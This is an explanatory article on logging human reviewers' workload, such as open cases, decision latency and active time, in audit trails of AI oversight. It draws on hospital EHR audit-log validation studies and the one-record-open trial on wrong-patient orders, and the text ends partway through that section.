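# Recording reviewers' workload in the audit trails of AI oversight

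## Audit trails, human oversight of AI and what workload means

An audit log, or audit trail, is a machine-written, time-stamped list of who did what to which record. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide cases often have a person, called the reviewer, check the AI system's output. The reviewer can approve, change or reject the output, and the software adds this decision to the log. The log entries that show how the reviewer handled the output make up the oversight record.

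Oversight records tend to contain little detail. An entry such as "approved by reviewer 14 at 15:02" looks the same whether the reviewer studied the case for ten minutes or cleared it among several hundred others that afternoon. If the decision turns out to be wrong, an investigator can establish who approved it and when, but not how many other cases the reviewer had open, how long the reviewer looked at this one, or whether a phone call interrupted the review. These conditions strongly affect whether the check was worth anything. Researchers in hospitals have worked on this problem for years, turning a security log into a measure of clinicians' work.

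### The hospital audit log

An electronic health record (EHR) is software that clinicians use to read and write patient records and place orders. Every certified EHR in the United States must keep an audit log of each time a user views, edits or prints any part of a patient's record, according to *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022).

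The log exists for security. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of health information. Its 2003 Security Rule requires hospitals and their contractors to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold patient data. *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2026), the current text in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, also requires them to give each user a unique name or number and review the logs regularly.

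Hospitals depend on audit logs more than most organisations do because they cannot restrict a record to a few named people. An unconscious patient may need care from a doctor who has never treated them. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says that access rules cannot foresee every emergency, so in those cases checking the log afterwards becomes the main control. *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), a newsletter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), says that audit trails also help hospitals find improper access, trace unauthorised disclosures, detect intruders and software faults, and gather evidence after a breach, but it does not list measuring anyone's work as a use.

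HIPAA also doesn't specify what the log should contain, as HHS acknowledges. The details come from the government's separate rules for certifying EHR software. The certification text, *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), requires logging to be on by default and allows only a limited set of users to switch it off. The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete entries, and it must detect whether anyone has altered the log. HHS's slides on the *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026) list this criterion among the planned removals, but the final rule of 26 October 2026 kept every privacy and security requirement, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026).

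The required fields are few. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set them out in the documentation for one of their own record viewers, CDC's *Audit Logging*:

- the time at which the user entered the record and the time at which the user left it
- the time to which newly entered data refer, if the user enters them late
- the patient
- the user
- the type of action, such as a query, change, deletion, copy or printout
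- the category of data, such as test results or pharmacy data

The technical standard behind this list also has a field for the duration of access. US regulators first included it in the requirement and later removed it, so anyone who wants a duration has to subtract one time from another. Four fields are enough for most research. Lou, Baratta and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*, describe each entry as an action, a time, a patient and a user.

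Researchers took up this security record because the alternatives were poor. Rule and colleagues explain that direct observation gives rich detail but is slow and expensive, and that the observer's presence can bias the result. Surveys cost less, but respondents tend to agree with the question or give answers that make them look good. The log accumulates automatically for every clinician, all day. Rule and colleagues found 33 studies from the two and a half years before July 2019 whose investigators derived their own measures of EHR use from audit logs, and 53 from the two and a half years after.

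Audit logs are convenient but hard to interpret. A year of raw logs from one institution can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and hardly any of it describes work in terms a clinician would recognise. An analyst who sees that a doctor opened a set of laboratory results has to decide whether the doctor was reviewing the chart or answering a patient's message.

### What a reviewer of AI decisions does

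*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines human oversight as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. A person may approve each output, watch a running system and step in when something goes wrong, correct a result, press a stop button, or re-examine an output after someone contests it. Some reviewers see every output, while others see only a sample.

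Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. In one of their examples, a radiologist uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The radiologist checks the tool's output and notices an error, judges that it could endanger the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report.

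Of these steps, only the change to the report is certain to be logged. When the radiologist agrees with the tool, there is nothing to change, and the oversight record contains an approval that could have followed careful monitoring and assessment or no thought at all. An override is a fair sign that somebody looked, so it is stronger evidence of oversight than an approval alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Employers can encourage it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

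Both groups of researchers treat time as a condition of effective oversight. Langer and colleagues list workload among the human factors and time among the contextual ones. In the radiology example, Gaube and colleagues include the time available for reviewing AI outputs when describing the organisation, and they note that people can miss a warning sign if it appears too briefly. A record of the reviewer's time and caseload would therefore let an auditor check whether conditions allowed effective oversight. It is harder to tell whether the oversight worked, since a reviewer with one open case and ten minutes to spare can still approve it without examining it properly.

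Hospitals must keep access logs whether or not AI is involved. Legal duties to keep logs for AI systems are newer, and in Europe they come mainly from the EU's AI Act.

### Demands, activity and strain

Workload is the demand that work places on a person in a given period, including how many cases they have, how difficult the cases are, and how soon they are due. Activity is what the person does in the software. Strain is what the person feels as a result, such as fatigue or burnout. A log directly captures only activity. The term "workload" is used for all three in everyday speech and in some research.

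A reviewer's workload can differ from the activity recorded in the log. If two reviewers each receive 60 equally difficult cases in a morning, their workload is the same. But one might open every attachment and leave 900 log entries, while the other approves from the summary screen and leaves 120. An analyst who measured workload by log entries would conclude that the second reviewer had an easy morning, when that reviewer had skipped most of the checking, perhaps because 60 cases were too many. In AI oversight, activity per case may well fall as demands rise. To distinguish light work from neglected work, a log therefore needs an independent count of the cases waiting as well as a record of activity.

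Anaesthesia offers a good test of how closely activity follows demands, because American anaesthetists already score the demands of each case for billing. Lou and colleagues counted every logged action by 405 anaesthesia clinicians at eight hospitals and surgical centres, about 8.3 million actions over 31,688 cases, and compared the counts with the billing scores. Activity broadly rose with demands. The median was 151 actions for cases lasting under an hour and 433 for cases of four hours or more. Cases with sicker patients also involved more actions, with a median of 179 for the healthiest group and 218 for the next.

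The number of actions tracked the complexity of the procedure less closely. Procedures with a complexity score of 3 had a median of 206 actions, while those with a score of 4 had a median of 171. When Lou and colleagues averaged the figures for each type of procedure, action counts and billed units (the sum of patient severity, procedural complexity and time) correlated at 0.91. The correlation for individual cases was 0.75, so billed units accounted for a little over half of the variation in actions between cases.

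It is unclear which of the two measures is at fault for the rest. Lou and colleagues treat the action count as a reasonable proxy for real workload and infer that the billing system underpays for very sick patients. But sick patients may simply require more documentation, and a difficult procedure may keep an anaesthetist's hands and eyes away from the computer. The study cannot settle this because it has no third measure of the demands on clinicians. It also left out gastroenterology, where clinicians handle many cases with rapid turnover and use the EHR differently. That exclusion makes it harder to apply the method to AI oversight, where high volume and rapid turnover are often normal.

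Inferring strain from activity is harder still. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which clinicians' sex and workplace culture predicted burnout better than their EHR use did. Logs also can't directly measure cognitive load, the mental effort that a task takes. Long pauses or frequent returns to the same document may suggest it, but they can have other causes.

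### A worked example

Suppose reviewer 14 is checking an AI system's recommendations on three insurance claims, A, B and C. The software logs each time the reviewer opens a claim or document and each time they make a decision. A decision closes the claim.

| Event | Time | Claim | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:50:00 | A | Opens claim; recommendation appears |
| 2 | 14:51:30 | B | Opens claim; recommendation appears |
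| 3 | 14:53:00 | C | Opens claim; recommendation appears |
| 4 | 14:53:40 | C | Approves |
| 5 | 14:54:30 | B | Opens test results |
| 6 | 14:56:00 | B | Opens treatment history |
| 7 | 14:57:30 | B | Rejects |
| 8 | 14:58:00 | A | Returns to claim |
| 9 | 15:01:00 | A | Opens doctor's letter |
| 10 | 15:02:00 | A | Approves |

Concurrency is the number of cases the reviewer has opened but not yet decided at the moment of a decision, including the one being decided. At event 4 all three claims are open, so the concurrency is 3. At event 7 claim C has been decided, so it is 2. At event 10 only claim A is still open, so it is 1.

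Decision latency is the time from when an item appears on the reviewer's screen to the decision. For C it runs from 14:53:00 to 14:53:40, or 40 seconds. For B it runs from 14:51:30 to 14:57:30, or 6 minutes. For A it runs from 14:50:00 to 15:02:00, or 12 minutes.

Attention switching means moving from one case's record to another within a session, whatever the cause. From top to bottom, the claim column lists A, B, C, C, B, B, B, A, A, A. That makes four switches: A to B, B to C, C to B and B to A.

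These figures need to be read together. The reviewer left claim A after 90 seconds and came back at 14:58:00, so A was the claim in use for at most 5 minutes 30 seconds of the 12 minutes recorded. Read alone, the 12 minutes and the concurrency of 1 make the review look more thorough and calmer than it was. The approval of C deserves a closer look than A does, because it took 40 seconds with two other claims open.

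An oversight record that kept only the decisions would consist of events 4, 7 and 10, the last of which is the entry for reviewer 14 at 15:02. Nobody could calculate any of the measures from that record, because they all depend on when the claims were opened.

Even the full log records nothing between 14:58:00 and 15:01:00. Reviewer 14 may have spent those three minutes reading claim A carefully or taking a break. Rule and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in hospital logs, where a three-minute gap can mean that the clinician was reading a note or had stepped away. Huilgol and colleagues add that a log may overstate a doctor's time when the doctor leaves a session open to see a patient, and understate it when several windows are open at once.

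Analysts usually handle gaps in a log by choosing an inactivity threshold and assuming that the person had stopped working during any longer gap. With a five-minute threshold, reviewer 14's working time on claim A comes to 5 minutes 30 seconds. With a two-minute threshold that discards the whole of any longer gap, the same log gives 2 minutes 30 seconds. Only a comparison with what people were doing at their screens can show which threshold is more accurate.

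## How well hospital logs measure work: tests against observers, screen recordings and clinicians' own reports

Anyone who measures work from an audit log makes two claims. The first is that a clinician whose log adds up to 40 minutes spent about 40 minutes in the EHR. The second is that more minutes or actions mean a heavier workload. In their 2022 review of log research, Rule and colleagues use "criterion validity" for a measure's agreement with a gold standard such as direct observation, and "construct validity" for its relation to what the researcher cares about, such as the burden of documentation. Hospital researchers have shown that logs closely estimate how long a clinician was logged in. The evidence that they can estimate how long the clinician was working is much weaker, and few studies have checked whether either figure tracks workload.

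### Turning gaps into minutes

Analysts estimate active time from a log by adding up the gaps between actions, after dropping or shortening any gap longer than the inactivity threshold. Suppose a clinician performs seven actions over 667 seconds (a little over 11 minutes), with gaps of 3, 4, 20, 40, 200 and 400 seconds between them.

| Rule | Sum | Active time |
|---|---|---|
| Drop gaps over 5 seconds | 3 + 4 | 7 seconds |
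| Cap each gap at 5 seconds | 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 | 27 seconds |
| Drop gaps over 45 seconds | 3 + 4 + 20 + 40 | 67 seconds |
| Cap each gap at 1 minute | 3 + 4 + 20 + 40 + 60 + 60 | 187 seconds |
| Drop gaps over 5 minutes | 3 + 4 + 20 + 40 + 200 | 267 seconds |

The threshold accounts for most of this range, but how analysts treat longer gaps also matters. Analysts who drop a gap assume that the clinician did no work during it, while those who cap it assume that the clinician worked until the threshold and then stopped. At a threshold of five seconds, capping gives almost four times as much active time as dropping. It also counts both a 20-second look at a test result and a 400-second absence as five seconds of active time.

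No threshold suits every gap. The five-minute rule counts the 200 seconds, which is correct if the clinician spent them reading a long letter but not if the clinician was on the telephone about another patient.

### What Epic and Cerner count

Many hospitals leave this calculation to the company that sells them the EHR. *Refining Vendor-Defined Measures to Accurately Quantify EHR Workload* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic and Cerner together held more than half of the US hospital market in 2022. Both companies turn event logs into ready-made measures, which managers see on a dashboard.

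Epic uses a threshold of five seconds, but published descriptions differ on how it treats longer gaps. The table in the 2022 review by Rule and colleagues defines active use as periods with gaps of under five seconds between clicks or keystrokes, which suggests that Epic drops longer gaps. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*, a study that used Epic's data, describes a counter that stops after five seconds without a click, keystroke or mouse movement, which sounds more like capping. In the example above, dropping gives 7 seconds and capping gives 27. The gaps in Epic's own data are probably shorter than those in an audit log, because its counter also picks up mouse movements and keystrokes.

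Cerner's rule counts a clinician as active if they meet either of two conditions. The original version of the 2022 review gave only the first, which is more than 15 keystrokes, 3 mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement in a minute. *Correction to: Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (2022) added the second, which is that logged events occur less than 45 seconds apart. The omission matters for slow, careful work. A doctor who opens a new document every 40 seconds makes one or two clicks a minute, and would count as active throughout under the full rule but look inactive under the first condition alone if the mouse otherwise stayed still.

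Researchers who calculate their own measures have used thresholds of 30 seconds, 45 seconds, 1 minute, 90 seconds and 5 minutes. Others divide the day into blocks of one or five minutes and count every block that contains any activity. In the 2022 review, 58 articles measured active time, but only 34 explained how they defined it or pointed to an explanation. Seventeen articles reported EHR time that researchers had calculated themselves, and only five of these used the same definition of activity and the same denominator, such as a day, as another article.

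Vendor measures do better on this point, since 39 of the 40 vendor-based articles could be matched with at least one other. But outsiders cannot easily inspect these measures. Arndt and colleagues write that neither Epic's nor Cerner's method has been publicly validated, and that both probably undercount activities such as reading notes. One article in the 2022 review mentions a Cerner validation against direct observation of 337 clinicians in five health systems, but Cerner had not published the results.

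Both groups of researchers point out that vendors may also change their methods without warning. If active time then falls by a tenth between March and April, a hospital can't tell whether its doctors worked less or the software counted differently. An oversight record can avoid this problem by keeping the raw times of each action and the version of the counting rule used for each summary figure, so that an analyst can recalculate the old months under the new rule.

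### Tests against observers

The natural way to check a log is to have an observer time the clinician, but few researchers have done so. *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, a 2020 review by Rule, Chiang and Hribar, covered 85 studies that used audit logs to observe clinical work. Only 19 validated their results in any way, and 9 used direct observation.

The errors in those studies went in both directions. For EHR time per patient visit, one log-based measure gave 4.3 minutes where observers timed 3.0, an overestimate of 43%. Another gave 1.6 minutes where observers timed 2.4, an underestimate of 33%. Logs measured the length of whole appointments more accurately. Two studies found overestimates of 4% and 29%, and a third found an underestimate of 14%. Appointments are longer, so an error of a minute or two at either end is a smaller share of the total.

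One study also used observation to check how it had sorted logged actions into activities, and found that 5.9% of the actions were assigned to the wrong activity.

Four studies in the 2020 review recalculated their results under different assumptions, and none reported a significant change. One of them doubled the idle-time threshold, from 5 minutes to 10. The difference between Epic's five seconds and five minutes is sixtyfold, so that result is only limited evidence about the choice hospitals face.

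Several of the direct comparisons come from ophthalmology clinics. Visit lengths estimated from EHR timestamps were within three minutes of the observed time for 76.6% to 80% of appointments. Estimates of time spent in the EHR were within three minutes for 65% to 69%, and 17% to 24% were off by more than five minutes. Three minutes is a generous margin for EHR time. In the study with the 43% overestimate, done at an ophthalmology centre, observed EHR time averaged only three minutes per visit, so even an estimate of zero would be within the margin for a visit with average EHR time.

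In primary care, Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022) report much closer agreement in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*. Observers timed 101 visits to nine doctors at three clinics, and the log-based measures differed from the observed times by less than 0.8 minutes. This is partly because the researchers used the observed visits to refine their method. Logs don't record when a doctor enters or leaves the examination room, because the doctor isn't using a computer at that moment. To fill these "black holes", as they call them, the researchers drew random values from the distribution of durations in the observed visits. They also reviewed the visits with large discrepancies and adjusted their algorithms.

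The same observations therefore served to build and test the measure, which tends to make agreement look better than it would be on new visits. Random filling is also reliable only for averages, because the errors largely cancel out across a thousand visits. For one visit that ended in harm, the filled-in minutes are a guess, and an investigator should not treat them as a record of what the doctor did.

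By the end of 2021 log research had grown quickly, but validation had not kept up. The 2022 review by Rule and colleagues covers 102 articles, of which eight reported a validation of their own:

- three compared trainees' working hours, as derived from logs, with self-reports or satellite location data
- two compared log-derived links between patients and clinicians with self-reports or the findings of COVID-19 contact tracers
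- two compared EHR time with clinicians' own estimates
- one compared login time with screen recordings

Only three of the eight tests covered time in the EHR. Two compared the logged time with clinicians' estimates from memory, and the third compared it with screen recordings. Clinicians' estimates are a weak standard for checking minutes, though they may reflect how heavy the work felt.

### The screen-recording study

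Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, made that comparison in a 36-bed children's intensive care unit at Stanford. The hospital already recorded EHR sessions for technical support and kept the videos for 14 days. A researcher watched the videos and noted when each clinician logged in, logged out or became inactive, and a colleague independently checked a fifth of them. The final sample was 31 clinicians and 91 clinician-days (one clinician's EHR use on one day).

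Total time from login to logout was nearly the same in the log and on video. The median day was 61 minutes in the log and 63 on video, and the two totals were within 15 minutes of each other on 83.5% of days. The correlation was 0.98, and each logged minute corresponded to 0.95 observed minutes.

This is a less demanding test than the correlation suggests. The log records login and logout times, and the researcher read the same two times off a video. The daily totals also ranged from 2 minutes to almost seven hours, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The result shows that the hospital's login data were sound, but not what the clinicians were doing while logged in.

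Sinha and colleagues calculated active time from the gaps between logged actions, capping each gap at one minute. This measure had a correlation of 0.72 with active time on video, and the median day had 10 active minutes according to the log and 47 according to the video. Total logged-in time was a better guide to active time, with a correlation of 0.95, although each logged-in minute contained only about 0.75 active minutes.

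The video figure includes some absences, because Sinha and colleagues counted a clinician as inactive only if the computer eventually locked itself, which took 5 to 15 minutes depending on the workstation. A clinician who went to a bedside for four minutes was counted as active the whole time. The log-based figure probably misses a good deal of reading, so the true amount of work is likely to lie between the two figures.

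The size of the discrepancy also depended on the job:

| Role | Active minutes per day, log | Active minutes per day, video |
|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians (senior doctors in charge) | 5 | 38.5 |
| Fellows (doctors in specialist training) | 26 | 96.5 |
| Advanced practice providers and hospitalists | 51 | 125 |

According to the log, the last group worked in the EHR ten times as long as the attending physicians, but on video the ratio was a little over three. A measure can correlate well with observation across a whole department and still be unfair to some of the people in it. Perhaps the senior doctors read more and typed less, which would leave longer gaps between their logged actions, but the study did not test this.

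Some of the same researchers have since looked for better thresholds. In a 2025 study, *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues trained software to identify from screen recordings which task a clinician was doing and whether the clinician was active. They developed it on 111 minutes of simulated work and tested it on 86 minutes of real recordings. The software assigned time to the right kind of task with 94% accuracy and detected 90.6% of switches between tasks.

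The method was less consistent at measuring active time. It did better on tasks that visibly change the screen, such as reviewing results, than on subtler ones, such as writing notes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the threshold should vary with the task. Their sample is far too small to set those thresholds, but the method could produce them without an observer watching every video.

### Scripted tests in Toronto

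A hospital can also test its measures without watching real clinicians. *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* describes how a mental health hospital in Toronto did this with its EHR vendor, Cerner. Staff wrote scripts based on doctors' common tasks and created fictional patients in a test copy of the EHR. A research assistant then worked through ten test runs over three days, pausing to imitate interruptions. A spreadsheet recorded when each task ended, and a screen recording let the team time everything again.

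The team compared eight measures with the vendor's figures and found differences of 9% to 60%. Total EHR time and time on orders were within 20%, but time on documentation and chart review differed by 57% to 60% on one of the three days. The team also reported a 124% underestimate of time spent on allergies, which is outside the 9% to 60% range, and noted that percentage differences grow quickly when a task takes less than 30 seconds per patient.

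These tests were useful mainly because the team could trace the discrepancies to their causes. An observer with a stopwatch would have noticed that the totals disagreed but might not have found out why. The vendor's software counted a patient as seen only if the doctor completed a certain action, such as filling in a form. In some cases the timer assigned documentation time to a different part of the chart because the text box sat inside a larger page.

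The paper acknowledges that one research assistant following a script can't represent the variety of real doctors. It suggests that hospitals with large errors look at percentage changes over time rather than absolute minutes, but that works only while the error stays constant. For example, after a hospital introduces an AI tool that drafts notes, doctors who used to type for ten minutes might spend ten minutes reading and correcting the draft. They would produce fewer keystrokes and longer gaps, so a measure with a short inactivity threshold would show a large time saving where there was none.

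### Rival definitions of after-hours work

Even with perfect timing, analysts have to decide which minutes count. Researchers often use work outside normal hours as a sign of overload, for example, but they define it differently. In the 2022 review, Rule and colleagues found 22 articles that defined it by the clock, using seven different sets of hours. Clinicians' schedules were the basis in 22 articles, some of which also used the clock, and these differed over whether to include lunch breaks and the half-hour or hour around appointments.

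Suppose a doctor's last appointment on a Tuesday ends at 5 pm, and the doctor then works in the EHR without a break until 7 pm. The definitions that Arndt and colleagues describe give five counts for the same evening:

| Measure | What it counts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, Time Outside 7 am to 7 pm | Time before 7 am and after 7 pm on days with appointments | 0 |
| Cerner, Time After Hours | Weekends, and weekdays before 6 am and after 6 pm | 60 |
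| Epic, Pajama Time | Weekends, and weekdays before 7 am and after 5:30 pm | 90 |
| Epic, Time Outside Scheduled Hours | Time from 30 minutes after the last appointment, or up to 30 minutes before the first | 90 |
| Arndt and colleagues' proposal | All time outside appointments | 120 |

The 30-minute allowance distorts comparisons between people. Arndt and colleagues describe two physicians who each see patients for 24 hours a week, one over five days and the other over three. Epic's measure leaves out up to five hours a week for the first physician and three for the second, because the first starts and finishes clinic more often. If both do the same work at the same times relative to their clinics, the physician with the three-day schedule can appear to do two more hours of after-hours work a week. A manager might then send that physician for training in using the EHR faster.

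Changing the definition of working hours may also change a study's findings. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours*, a study of primary care paediatricians, found no association between EHR use and the doctor's sex. The same group had earlier found that female physicians spent more time in the EHR during working hours. The researchers suggest that the findings may differ because the earlier work defined working hours by the clock, while the later study used doctors' actual schedules.

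Standard measures would remove some of this confusion. Sinsky, Rule and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics for assessing physician activity using electronic health record log data*, proposed seven: total EHR time, work outside of work, time on documentation, time on prescriptions, time in the inbox, teamwork on orders, and the undivided attention that patients receive. The American Medical Association, in *7 key ways to gauge physician time lost to EHR work*, explains that the proposal expresses the time measures per eight hours of scheduled patient time, so that part-time and full-time doctors can be compared. For work outside of work, the formula is:

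hours in the EHR outside appointments ÷ hours of scheduled appointments × 8

Suppose each of the two physicians above works ten hours a week in the EHR outside appointments, including all the half-hours that Epic omits. The correct value for both is 10 ÷ 24 × 8, or about 3.3 hours. With Epic's exclusions, the five-day physician scores 1.7 and the three-day physician 2.3, so a standard formula doesn't help much if the vendor's input is already biased.

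The seven measures also leave out much of what an overseer of AI would want to know, such as how many cases a clinician has open and how often someone interrupts the work. Undivided attention comes closest to measuring working conditions, but Sinsky and colleagues call it aspirational, and only one of the 102 articles in the 2022 review measured it.

### From time to workload

Even an accurate count of minutes may not reflect the demands on the clinician. Researchers often measure workload from logs and then use it to calculate how much the EHR contributes to burnout. In *Conceptual considerations for using EHR-based activity logs to measure clinician burnout*, Kannampallil, Abraham and colleagues (2021) argue that this step needs support from a theory of what burnout is and how it arises. They ask researchers to standardise the measurement of EHR activity, collect other kinds of data alongside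 it, and use suitable instruments to assess burnout and its effects.

Two doctors may each spend two hours in the EHR on a Sunday, one to clear the inbox before a quiet Monday and the other to catch up after falling three days behind. Only other data, such as the size of the backlog or the doctors' own accounts, could distinguish the two cases.

Few studies link logs to strain. Of the observational studies in the 2022 review, seven examined burnout, one staff turnover and one stress. Rule and colleagues describe the association between burnout and EHR time outside scheduled hours as strong, but the 2020 study they cite, by Adler-Milstein and colleagues, found that after-hours time and message volume were associated with exhaustion among primary care clinicians and not with cynicism, another component of burnout. There is even less evidence on turnover, and the vendor-based studies covered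 only physicians and advanced practice providers, not nurses.

A larger study of 1,310 clinicians at Duke University, *Clinician Burnout Associated With Sex, Clinician Type, Work Culture*, compared Epic's usage figures for April 2019 with a staff survey from the following month. It linked burnout to sex, profession, workplace culture and EHR use. The usage figures relied on Epic's five-second rule. If that rule undercounts reading more for some clinicians than for others, the error would tend to make any real link between time and burnout harder to detect.

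In *Predicting physician burnout using clinical activity logs*, Lou, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained machine-learning models to predict trainee doctors' scores on a monthly burnout survey, using measures of workload and time from their audit logs. Even a very accurate model of this kind would have limited use in oversight, because it would estimate how a reviewer felt over a month, while an investigator usually needs to know whether one approval received proper attention.

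*Cumulated time to chart closure*, a 2024 study, links burnout to a measure based on how long clinicians take to close their patients' charts. This delay may reflect workload better than active time does, because an unfinished chart is work the clinician still has to do. For a reviewer of AI output, the equivalent would be the number and age of the cases still waiting.

Cognitive effort is harder to measure than time or backlog. One approach looks at the order of a clinician's actions and ignores how long they take. An analyst trains a language model on long sequences of logged actions, treating each action as a word, so that it learns to estimate the probability of the next action. The analyst then scores how surprising each action was with the formula −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave it. An action with a probability of 1 in 2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability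 of 1 in 64 scores 6 bits. A high average suggests that the clinician has left the usual routine, perhaps because the case is difficult or something else needed attention.

This approach can miss hard thinking that leaves a very ordinary sequence of actions in the log. A doctor who spends five minutes deciding between two drugs may open the chart, open the test results and place an order, exactly as in an easy case. The problem would be worse for a reviewer whose software only lets them open a case, read it, and approve or reject it. Nearly every sequence would be predictable, so the score would hardly vary with effort.

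The simplest way to test whether any of these measures tracks effort is to ask people how demanding the work was. In the standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task they have just done, along with their effort, frustration and performance. None of the eight validations in the 2022 review used it. Two compared log-derived EHR time with clinicians' reports, but those reports covered hours, not difficulty, so the claim that log measures reflect workload still lacks this test.

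### What to validate again for reviewers of AI output

Reviewers of AI output mostly read, which leaves less of a trail than the notes clinicians type and the orders they place in an EHR. The thresholds hospitals use would probably fail first on this reading time, since a reviewer who studies a recommendation for three minutes and then clicks once would be credited with only five seconds under a five-second cap. An organisation that wants to measure active time has to record a sample of its own reviewers and choose a threshold for each kind of case. Screen recordings alone won't be enough, because a motionless screen looks the same whether the reviewer is reading or has left the room. The organisation also needs an observer, a camera or an eye tracker to monitor the reviewer.

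Errors also have to be small enough for the decisions in question. Sinha and colleagues compared totals for a whole day, and on 93.4% of days the log came within 30 minutes of the video. For a reviewer who decides 300 cases a day, a 30-minute error could mean six seconds on every case, or ten minutes on three cases and none on the rest. A daily comparison can't distinguish the two, so a validation for oversight has to compare the log with observation case by case.

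Work done in other software needs a separate check. Hospital researchers met this problem when measuring inbox work. Vendors count only the time spent on inbox screens, but answering a message often involves looking up test results elsewhere, so some researchers count all the time between opening a message and replying to it. Similarly, a reviewer of insurance claims might consult a policy document or phone a doctor before rejecting a recommendation. The review tool would log none of this, so the most careful reviewers could look the least active.

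To test the link with workload, reviewers could fill in the NASA Task Load Index at the end of selected shifts, and analysts could check whether the log measures and the number of waiting cases rise and fall with the scores. They should check this separately for each role and level of experience, because the one-minute rule gave uneven results across the Stanford clinicians.

Time and workload matter in oversight because they may affect whether reviewers catch mistakes. An organisation can test this by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases. If reviewers catch 90% of them when the log shows two open cases and 60% when it shows ten, the workload measure is useful however accurately it measures minutes. If the catch rate stays the same, the organisation has little reason to collect the measure.

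The tests would need repeating once reviewers know that managers look at the figures. The Stanford clinicians had no reason to change how they worked, since the hospital made the recordings for technical support. A reviewer who expects questions about any decision made in under a minute can open a case and wait until the minute has passed before approving it. The log would still measure the time correctly, but the extra time would no longer be evidence of checking.

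## Concurrency: the trial that limited how many patient records could be open

The number of cases a person has open is one of the easier working conditions to log. In a large randomised trial, hospital researchers tested whether clinicians allowed to open up to four patients' records at once placed more orders for the wrong patient than clinicians limited to one. They found no difference, and the US government later withdrew its advice that clinicians should have only one record open. But the researchers varied only the limit, and according to the log, clinicians with a limit of four usually had one record open.

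### The one-record rule

Clinicians rarely order a drug or test for the wrong patient, but they place so many orders that the mistakes add up. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, cite studies in which more than 99.9% of orders were for the correct patient, and an estimate that about 600,000 orders a year in the United States are for the wrong one.

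The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US agency responsible for health software policy, publishes safety checklists for hospitals called SAFER Guides. One of them, *Patient Identification* (2016), recommended that an EHR display only one patient's record at a time on the same computer. ONC reasoned that distractions are common and that a distracted clinician might read or type in the wrong record. It acknowledged that working on several patients at once might save time, but thought the risk might outweigh the gain. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, had given similar advice in 2015. Both recommendations rested on expert opinion, according to *Effects on wrong-patient errors by limiting access to concurrently open ERH charts* (Myronuk, 2023), a review of the later evidence.

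The best evidence for the distraction argument came from Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*. They used order data to find likely wrong-patient orders soon after they happened, then phoned the clinicians to ask what had gone wrong. Earlier research using focus groups and surveys had attributed such errors to clicks on the wrong name in a list. In the interviews, these clicks accounted for only 10.6% of the errors and interruptions for 80.6%. Clinicians described opening another patient's record to deal with an interruption, then mistakenly placing the first patient's order there.

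This mechanism is plausible, but it only weakly supports a one-record rule. The interviews covered only errors, so we can't tell from them how often interruptions also came before correct orders. A one-record limit also doesn't stop a colleague's question or a secure message from interrupting the work. A doctor who closes patient A's record to answer a question about patient B can still forget to switch back.

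Many hospitals did not follow the advice. *A national survey assessing the number of records allowed open* covered 167 facilities whose software could open several records at once. Of these, 38.3% let users open one record at a time, 17.4% allowed two and 44.3% allowed three or more.

### The retract-and-reorder measure

To test the rule, researchers needed a reliable count of wrong-patient orders, which voluntary reports don't provide. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, Jason Adelman, who led both the 2013 study and the later trial, compares such reports with an automated measure he developed. Staff in one study reported an average of nine wrong-patient orders per hospital in a year, while the automated measure found more than 5,000 in a single large medical centre in a year.

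The measure looks for a retract-and-reorder event, which has three steps:

1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels the order within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

The rule is easy to automate, but it catches only some errors. In these examples, a doctor orders a drug in patient A's record at 10:02:

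| What happens next | Was the first order an error? | Does the measure count it? |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor cancels at 10:05 and orders the drug for patient B at 10:07 | Yes | Yes |
| The doctor cancels at 10:14 and orders the drug for patient B at 10:16 | Yes | No, the cancellation came too late |
| A pharmacist cancels at 10:05 and the doctor orders the drug for patient B at 10:07 | Yes | No, a different person cancelled |
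| Nobody notices and patient A receives the drug | Yes | No |
| The doctor cancels at 10:05 because the order is a duplicate, and patient B happens to need the same drug at 10:07 | Not a wrong-patient error | Yes |

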